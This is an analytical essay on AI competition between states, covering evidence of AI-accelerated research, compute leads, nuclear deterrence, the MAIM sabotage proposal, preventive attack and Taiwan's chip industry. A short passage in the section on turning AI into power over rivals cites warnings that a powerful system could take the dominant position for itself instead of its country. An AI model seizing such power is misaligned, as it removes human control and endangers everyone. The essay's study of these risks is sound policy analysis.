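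Better monitoring can do harm in the middle of that range, so partial transparency could be worse than either less or more. Without better monitoring, a firm might stop first in the hope that its rival will follow. If it will soon know whether the rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait, and a rival that reasons the same way will wait too. Even faster monitoring removes this problem because a firm that stops can count on a prompt response.

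The assumption that stopping is permanent is doubtful for states. A government that halts a project usually keeps the chips, the staff and the half-trained model, so it can start again in secret. Its rival would need to see the work stop, keep checking that it has not resumed, and have enough time to respond if it has.

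## How much is a lead worth, and how long does it last?

The more first place is worth compared with second, the more a government gains by rushing. The model of Abraham and colleagues leaves the size of that difference open. People who think it is enormous usually expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "complete world domination". They add that if no such advantage exists, the loser can catch up later.

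The argument that a lead in AI would become a decisive advantage goes roughly like this:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The country in front therefore pulls further ahead.
3. Its better AI gives it military or economic power over its rivals.
4. Those rivals can't respond in time.

If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 24 percent chance of holding. A government could doubt every step a little and still worry about the conclusion.

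### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, which may speed up progress. The best evidence for it comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

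The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

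A doubling in the rate of AI progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) AI progress depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply three times as much growth as before to double the total.

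Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

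These figures also show how much chips hold research back. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that compute alone limits the discovery of better methods. In that model, extra AI researchers add nothing, and AI can't set off runaway progress by improving its own software on the same chips. METR's finding counts against the strict version of this assumption, since AI labour seems to have sped up research at Anthropic.

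Google DeepMind found something different in its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on a new model, concludes that AI was automating some parts of the work, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

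Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a large share of the progress while only keeping progress from slowing. Still, Google's experience is a reason not to assume that METR's estimate holds for every leading laboratory.

Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next one grows. Suppose every new model makes researchers 50 percent more productive, but its successor takes 30 percent more work. Each model then takes 13 percent less time to develop than the last. If the first took six months, infinitely many models would be finished within 45 months, so something the example ignores, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress. If each successor took 70 percent more work instead, each model would take 13 percent longer than the last, and progress would slow.

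METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The finding surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. They now think that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably be able to do better in 2027 with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

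Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from using AI to write code, which laboratories have done for years, to a model that builds its successor with no human help, which is not yet possible but may be near. The dispute is over whether reaching that far end would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether the effects would arrive gradually. METR's estimate supports the claim that AI speeds up research, at least at one company, but it doesn't show what would happen at a stage no one has reached.

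### Does the leader pull further ahead?

A country whose research speeds up will pull away from its rivals unless they speed up too or learn what it has learned. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency that the American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of the Chinese. DeepSeek's researchers had estimated three to six months in October. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the American frontier by at least as much as the best Chinese models do. None of these figures is evidence that the American laboratories have pulled away.

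But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leader now progresses twice as fast, a follower six months behind is missing as much progress as the leader used to make in a year.

Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever laboratories have not released. Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that its pace has stayed the same apart from one unusually large step, but Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at its public models could argue this. A foreign government without access to the internal models could therefore miss the acceleration or overestimate it.

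Matching a given model gets cheaper with time. An older CNAS projection had the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a budget 3.5 times smaller could match today's leader in about 11 months. Wang's estimate is shorter, perhaps because followers also copy. The 11-month figure assumes that the follower can buy better chips as they appear, but CNAS expected export controls to deny China those chips and leave it further and further behind.

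Theft could shorten the lag much more abruptly. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the finished model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could take most of it overnight, and doubts that laboratories are on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. But China would have far fewer chips to run a stolen model on, so it could put fewer copies to work on building the next one.

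### Is compute the more durable lead?

Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, which matters more than its few months' lead in research. RAND made an earlier version of the argument in May 2025, observing that China lacks the economies of scale that let American companies deploy AI widely, try more approaches and reinvest the gains. Parrack uses the point to ask whether the United States could slow its frontier research for safety's sake, while continuing to deploy AI, without losing its advantage.

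Much of the answer depends on how compute turns into research speed. Doubling the chips doesn't halve the time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If speed grows with the square root of compute, then

*speed advantage = √(compute advantage) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9*

for a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That matches Parrack's own figure of about 1.9.

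If the American laboratory starts half a year ahead, measured at the Chinese laboratory's pace, and runs at full speed for a year with no leaks, its lead would grow to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 years. It could instead match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or paying customers. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as China does. By the square-root rule, the American laboratory would then work 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one with 57 percent of its own compute.

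The result depends a good deal on the square root, which is an assumption. Cotra starts from the idea that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives a square root if both laboratories have the same researchers and one has more chips for experiments. Once AI does the researchers' work, extra chips supply extra labour too. In the extreme case, 3.5 times the compute would give 3.5 times the speed. If research depends more on good judgement that chips can't supply, the advantage could be closer to 1.5 times.

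Parrack's second claim is that the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, even if their models were equally good. The advantage grows if China concentrates on research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and puts half into research, while the United States has 9 units and uses the same 0.5 to keep up. The United States then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17. This is the most favourable estimate for the United States, because it assumes a single American research effort. American laboratories compete with each other, and if four of them each used 0.5, the ratio would be 14.

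Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If the top American laboratory had a fifth of its country's compute, it would have 1.8 times as much as all of China, and its research would go 1.3 times as fast. It would fall behind if it had less than a ninth of American compute. Total pooling is unlikely, since it would leave China no chips to serve its own economy.

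Parrack also considers a more serious case, in which the United States slows down and export controls fail. In Rhodium Group's least favourable scenario, the gap in compute shrinks from sevenfold in 2027 to threefold in 2030. If the gap between laboratories shrank in the same proportion, from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, the advantage in research speed would drop from 1.9 times to 1.2 times. The argument for slowing down safely therefore depends heavily on controls that Chinese firms could avoid until November 2026 by renting chips abroad.

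The United States could also slow too much and lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times China's speed, a US laboratory three months behind would need a little over three months to catch up. That delay is tolerable if AI improves gradually, but it could be too long if the first country to fully automate research gains a lead that nobody can close. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how likely such a lead is.

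Slowing down may also delay a laboratory less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A laboratory that avoided such setbacks might reach the same point just as early at a steadier pace.

The argument is more reassuring in Washington than it would be in Beijing, because a lead in compute lasts longer than a lead in models. If the Chinese government accepted Parrack's numbers, it would expect that the United States could, for years, run nine AI workers for every one of China's.

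### How would better AI become power over a rival?

It is not obvious which lead would matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and a country could be ahead in one and behind in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, imagines that America has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

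Bauschard is responding to Dario Amodei, who argues that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A drone also needs minerals, components, a factory and a military unit that knows how to use it. If the factory takes three years to build, a rival six months behind in design may finish a similar design long before the leading country produces its first drone. Kyle Chan made a related point in written testimony to Congress in April 2026, saying that the American advantage would be decisive "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

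People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI would speed up the rest of the process too. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AI automates most or all labour, which speeds up both economic growth and technological progress, and overwhelming economic strength then becomes military strength. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

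A five-year lead is large but not clearly decisive. Air forces still fly aircraft designed in the 1970s, and an army gains nothing from a newer design until it has bought the equipment and trained people to use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon and Paul Scharre for the objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. AI may shorten those stages, but construction will still take time, and the rival will be using its own AI in the meantime.

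Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Bauschard describes a country attacking its rival's weapons and infrastructure in ways the rival can't detect, counter or recover from. A lead of a few months could then matter a great deal, but it would be fragile, because the victim might use its next model to find and repair the weaknesses. Parrack's count of AI workers is also relevant, since a country with nine times as many could assign several defenders to each attacker.

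All of this assumes that the leader controls its AI. Bauschard asks why the United States would still be in charge of a system powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a system might take the dominant position for itself. The more powerful someone expects AI to become, the less they can assume that the country that wins the race will hold that position.

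### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear power that is far behind in AI can still threaten retaliation. To dominate it by force, the leader would have to defeat its second strike. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways people fear AI could make this possible. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them first, or it might enable an impenetrable missile defence.

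Submarines survive because the sea is large and hard to see into, and mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding. An AI could combine faint signals from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and intercepted messages faster than any human staff. But it would have to be almost perfect. Suppose Arden wants to disarm Belmar, which has 100 mobile launchers, and that Arden's chance of destroying each launcher doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

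| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

At 95 percent, which would be astonishing, about five launchers escape. If each fires a missile with three warheads and Arden's defences stop each warhead 90 percent of the time, the chance of stopping all 15 is 21 percent. A single missed submarine could carry many more than 15 warheads.

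According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that the other side could thwart such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Belmar could build decoys, move its launchers more often or jam the sensors that look for them. Several of these measures cost little compared with a network of sensors and interceptors, and Belmar's own AI could help design them. Arden also can't test its system against Belmar's real forces, so its ministers would have to risk their cities on an untested system.

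However, the table treats each launcher's survival as independent, which overstates Belmar's security if the whole force shares a weakness. A cyberattack on Belmar's command system could stop all 100 launchers from receiving the order to fire. Rendall and colleagues note that such attacks might be secret, so a country could be in a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its command system. A threat to command and control is therefore more worrying than a better way to hunt submarines, and it also requires the least new hardware.

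Weapons and the countermeasures against them both take time to build. If the lead is several months, Fearon's position seems stronger, because Arden could hardly build a new missile defence before Belmar had copied the AI that designed it. That position would be harder to defend if the lead were many years, or if there were a sudden breakthrough in cyberattack.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even when states have secure deterrents, unjustified fears of a first strike could make them quick to launch in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rival governments could each expect to win.

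Nuclear weapons thus limit what a lead in AI is likely to achieve. The leading state might win markets, steal secrets and press its rivals hard in a trade dispute, but it would struggle to conquer a country with working nuclear forces.

### Short leads and closing windows

In the earlier example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, first place was worth 100, second place was worth 20, and restraint was stable once the danger exceeded 24. That threshold is proportional to the gap between the two prizes. If the loser can catch up within months and keeps a working deterrent, second place might be worth 80, and restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds 6. A small or short-lived advantage therefore favours a long standoff, because a country loses little by waiting.

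Doubt about how much a lead is worth does not have the same calming effect, because a government could still race for a decisive advantage it considers unlikely. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that first place is worth only 20 more than second, but a 10 percent chance that the winner takes everything, which it values at 1,000. The expected difference between first and second is 118, and the danger has to exceed 35 before restraint is stable.

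The belief that the opportunity is brief adds to the pressure. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has defended its lead in compute and democracies set the rules for AI, and another in which the United States has failed to act and Chinese companies are catching up. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, while China's chipmakers are still behind. Such forecasts can support stricter export controls or a deliberate slowdown as well as moving faster, and Lifland and colleagues want a pause. But a government that accepts the dates and doubts that anyone will slow down has a reason to deploy while it is still ahead.

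Bauschard warns that if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, China might feel it had to act before the advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American rush to get there first could turn China into the rival that Washington fears.

This can happen even if the belief is false. If Arden's ministers wrongly think that a six-month lead will bring lasting dominance, they may cancel their safety tests to get it. Belmar can know that they are wrong and still have to respond, because its own restraint no longer prevents the danger. There is also no obvious moment when someone could correct the mistake. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic's private data, but could conclude only that the company's July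 models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

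## Could the threat of sabotage or attack keep rivals in check?

A government that fears its rival's next AI system could try to stop the rival from finishing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, no state would try because each would expect its rivals to disable the project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

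MAIM combines a claim about the world with a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China can already cripple each other's largest AI projects, whether or not their governments have thought about it, and they recommend keeping things that way. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the proposal for mixing the two, and they examine only the claim. A great power could plausibly wreck a data centre, but it is harder to know whether it would dare to and whether the prospect would change its rival's plans.

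### How the threat would work

Suppose that Arden, one of the two invented rivals, is ahead in AI and Belmar is worried. Belmar first has to find out what Arden is doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect little difficulty with this, because intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, and most laboratories have lax security.

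Belmar then has to judge whether the project crosses a line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", an extreme form of recursive self-improvement in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. They would still accept research that people do with AI's help. A recursion threatens Belmar even if Arden keeps control of the result, because Arden may then be able to dominate it. If Arden loses control, everyone is in danger. Even Arden's allies would have reason to object.

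Ideally, Belmar makes its threat before Arden gets that far, and the two keep talking about what Belmar would accept. Because the threat applies to especially risky methods, Arden can avoid sabotage by choosing safer ones.

If Arden goes ahead anyway, Belmar escalates in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. Belmar might start with covert sabotage that spoils a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each step gives Arden a chance to reconsider and shows that Belmar may be willing to take the next.

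To keep such a conflict small, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, where even a missile attack would kill few people. Agreed inspections could later replace some of the spying.

If all this works, the result is a standoff in which both countries keep training frontier models but neither fully automates the research.

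### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers each have a secure second strike.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival finishes building |
| What triggers the response | Missiles in flight, which radar and satellites can detect | A way of doing research, mostly invisible from outside |
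| Does the threat survive the rival's first move? | Yes, if enough submarines or mobile launchers survive | Perhaps not, if the rival finishes its AI and uses it to block sabotage |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is when a state responds. The United States and China tolerate each other's nuclear weapons and would respond only if they were used, but under MAIM a state would respond while its rival was still building the AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair about timing but understates the risk, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

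In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower had much reason to strike first because neither could disarm the other that way. MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. AI may also have no equivalent of a second strike, as Tan suggested in comparing it with nuclear weapons. If Belmar waits too long, Arden may finish a system that can stop any sabotage. Belmar therefore has a reason to act early, and Arden has a reason to finish before Belmar acts.

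Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard, since nuclear deterrence has lasted even though reality has never quite matched its theory. MAIM is also only meant to last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. And it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because an attack that disables Arden's project does so whoever is responsible.

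Sabotage can delay Arden without anyone knowing who did it, but Belmar will struggle to make the same attack serve as a clear warning. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so Arden could mistake sabotage for an accident and miss the warning, or blame Belmar for a software fault.

### Can a state see what it would have to stop?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Belmar could see enough of Arden's work. Arden might spread training across many sites or put a data centre underground. Even if Arden hid nothing, Belmar might not be able to tell how dangerous the system was. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon.

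Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence. States that can't see what their rivals are doing may panic with or without MAIM, and MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept more openness. This is a reasonable comparison with an unrestrained race. But MAIM depends on detection, and Belmar's spies, without the inside access that METR had at Anthropic, would have to judge how far Arden had automated its research.

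The line is unclear. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", after taking something one thin slice at a time. If Arden automates 60 percent of its research this year, 70 percent next year and 80 percent the year after, no single increase looks worth a war. A rule against fully autonomous research would allow a great deal of acceleration before anyone broke it. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic, for example, would still count as AI-assisted research.

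Hendrycks and Khoja say that a line doesn't have to be exact to deter rivals. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

But this example concerns cyberattacks, which are among MAIM's main tools. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If the vague threat protects the power grid, it probably gives a data centre some protection too. The example therefore supports ambiguous red lines in general, but the threat it describes makes MAIM's red line harder to enforce.

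The other difficulty is whether a rival would have time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of catastrophe from AI, has argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, judges that this slower pace would probably give China time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough in methods could still surprise it.

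Suppose Belmar needs eight weeks to confirm what Arden is doing and four more to decide and prepare. It can act in time if superintelligence is six months away, but not if it is six weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could move the line earlier if a recursion turned out to come too close to superintelligence. An earlier line would give Belmar more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary research and make an attack harder to justify.

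### Would sabotage achieve enough?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the threat of sabotage or attack can work only if states can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and if interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. After an attack, a state could repair its data centres, move the training run elsewhere or restart it from a saved copy.

Spreading the work out makes sabotage less effective. Suppose Arden divides its chips equally among 20 sites and Belmar disables 16 of them. A training run that used every chip would now take five times as long on those that remain. Research as a whole would suffer less. If its speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the estimate for American and Chinese laboratories, a fifth of the chips gives

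*√0.2 ≈ 0.45*

of the original speed. Belmar would have destroyed four-fifths of Arden's computing power and only slightly more than halved the pace of its research. If AI were already doing the researchers' work, the loss could be closer to four-fifths.

A conflict that destroyed compute on both sides would also favour the side with more chips. With the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1, the ratio would not change if both countries lost 80 percent of theirs. The United States could probably replace its losses sooner, as long as it could still buy chips from Taiwan.

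Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this kind of deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently. Sabotage does little to stop people from finding better methods or designing better chips, which reduce the hardware a given system needs. Eventually a state may be able to go beyond today's frontier without a large data centre, leaving Belmar with no obvious target. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states could agree to keep their compute concentrated so that it stays vulnerable. They might, but states that agreed to this would already be cooperating to a remarkable degree.

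A delay may also fail to deter. Rehman and his co-authors point out that stopping a project voluntarily costs a state about as much as having a rival wreck it, since it loses the project either way. So it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to Arden, stopping is worth 0, and Belmar's sabotage would work 80 percent of the time. If Arden continues, it can expect

*0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × (extra cost of sabotage)*

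The extra loss is whatever Arden loses beyond the project itself, such as money already spent, chips that were doing other work, or safety from a wider conflict. Arden will stop only if this loss exceeds 25. If sabotage worked only half the time, the extra loss would have to exceed 100. Belmar can therefore threaten a smaller extra loss when its sabotage is more reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Arden would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least learn that it was aggressive. The argument about cost is sound. The argument about information holds only if Belmar can tell an aggressive Arden from a frightened one, and Arden would protect its data centres in either case.

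#### Hardened sites

MAIM looks most fragile because states may be able to protect, or harden, their AI projects against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve as governments take over or support the largest projects. AI systems could find and repair software faults around the clock and help guards watch for intruders. Cyberattacks have also done less targeted damage than people often imagine, even between states at war. If spies and hackers can no longer get in, Belmar loses its milder options and has only missiles left.

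Hendrycks and Khoja say that hardening would take a long time and seriously slow a project, and that a data centre's size and heat make it difficult to bury. They want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory has other reasons to improve its security, since foreign governments or criminals could otherwise steal its models, and the same measures also protect against sabotage. This creates another security dilemma, because Belmar can't easily tell whether Arden is protecting a valuable product or preparing a bid for dominance.

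Theft could even ease tensions. The same defender of MAIM notes that stealing a rival's model narrows the gap between the two states, and that this gap is what they fear. Belmar might not need to sabotage a system it could copy. If Arden's security improves enough to stop theft, Belmar also loses this less violent option.

### When would a trailing state attack?

A state can also launch a preventive attack, which is a strike on a rival that is growing stronger but isn't about to attack. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, a state strikes because it expects to be attacked at any moment. Preventive attacks don't require agreed red lines or an escalation ladder, and Belmar could launch one even if it knew nothing about MAIM. Belmar would have a motive if it believed that AI would soon let Arden dominate it and that Arden couldn't credibly promise not to.

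*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In its framework, the risk of a preventive attack depends on how much leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power, how well they think an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they expect to fight the rival anyway.

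Suppose Belmar values avoiding domination at 100. It sees a 30 percent chance that Arden's project will lead to domination, and thinks an attack would cut this to 20 percent. The attack then has an expected benefit of 10. But if it also brings a 20 percent chance of a major war, which Belmar would count as a loss of 200, the expected loss is 40, so Belmar should wait.

Either of two changes in belief would reverse the decision. If Belmar were 90 percent sure of domination and thought an attack would reduce the chance to 30 percent, the expected gain from attacking would be 60. Alternatively, Belmar might think war was coming anyway. If attacking raised the chance of war by only 4 percentage points, the expected loss would fall to 8, and even the original gain of 10 would outweigh it.

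Those conditions rarely come together. Leaders would have to be very confident about a technology that experts still argue over, and about an attack nobody has tried. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would probably delay the victim for an uncertain length of time and give it a strong reason to rebuild in secret.

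Some historical evidence supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. The United States knew roughly what to hit and had overwhelming military superiority, but it held back, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. This showed that data centres are now military targets, but it is weak evidence of what a state would do in peacetime, because Iran was already in conflict with the United States.

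According to the newsletter Import AI's account of the study, the danger rises when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and believe they have little time to act. A trailing state may also become more willing to attack as its other options disappear. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models.

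Burdette and Demelash find that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A desperate state in second place, which is what people usually worry about, would have to attack a stronger opponent over a threat that may never appear. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and may believe that its AI would make an attack more effective and reduce its own losses. The leader could therefore become more dangerous after it wins the race, particularly if its rival is only months behind.

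### Does Taiwan's chip industry prevent a war or invite one?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. The idea that this industry protects Taiwan from invasion is often called the "silicon shield". China's electronics industry buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips, and a war would interrupt the supply, which conquest wouldn't restore. Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, since they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Taiwan's importance also gives the United States a reason to defend it.

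Taiwan's "silicon shield" is weaker for AI chips than for chips in general. Washington has already cut China off from most of what TSMC makes for AI, so China would lose less if an attack stopped production. But the United States depends on Taiwan for nearly all its growth in AI compute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this a serious American weakness because a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply, and they urge the United States to make more advanced chips at home.

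This could make an attack on Taiwan look to Beijing like a way to slow American AI. China would need to stop only a few factories, or the ships and aircraft that serve them, instead of attacking hundreds of data centres on American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among AI development's vulnerabilities, and say that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

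Such an attack would work slowly, however, because it would stop the delivery of new chips but leave installed chips running. If the United States started with nine times China's compute and added none, while China doubled its own every year, China would need a little over three years to catch up. A government that feared an American superintelligence by next spring would therefore gain almost nothing from a blockade, though one that expected a ten-year contest might gain a good deal.

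Tighter U.S. export controls, including the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, reduce what China would lose in a war. New American chip factories would make an attack on Taiwan less useful to China, but might also make Americans less willing to fight for the island.

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded, so that China would gain less from conquest. This could deter a Chinese government that wants the factories, but not one that mainly wants the United States to lose them.

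Chips are unlikely to be the main cause of a war. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the AI race began, and its leaders would also have to weigh the chance of failure, the loss of trade and the danger of nuclear war. The AI race is more likely to affect when a government acts, if its leaders already think a war is worth fighting and believe waiting would weaken their position.

### What would this kind of standoff need?

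MAIM is useful only when one side's lead could become decisive, but slowly enough for the other side to notice and act. If AI improves gradually and the gap between rivals stays small, neither has much reason to risk a war over it. If progress is too sudden, neither has time to respond.

Mazarr doubts that this middle case is likely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes a long, calm transition somewhat harder to count on, though a doubling is far short of the sudden leap that Hendrycks and his colleagues fear.

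Another problem is that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe. Arden holds back only if it thinks Belmar sees the project as a mortal threat. But Burdette and Demelash's work suggests that seeing a rival's project this way makes a preventive attack more likely. Officials who convinced both governments that AGI would decide the world's future might make the threat of sabotage credible but also make war more likely. Import AI describes a similar dilemma over how much to tell policymakers about powerful AI.

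For this kind of deterrence to be stable, Belmar must therefore be able to see the most dangerous projects and disrupt them reliably by means well short of war. Arden must leave its projects somewhat exposed and believe that Belmar will leave them alone if Arden stays within the limit. If Belmar seems likely to sabotage Arden's data centres anyway, Arden gains nothing by holding back.

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they spread out, defend and harden their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI industry that could deter conflict without disrupting American progress. According to Hatz's review of nuclear analogies, Seth Baum and colleagues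 suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which is closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is.

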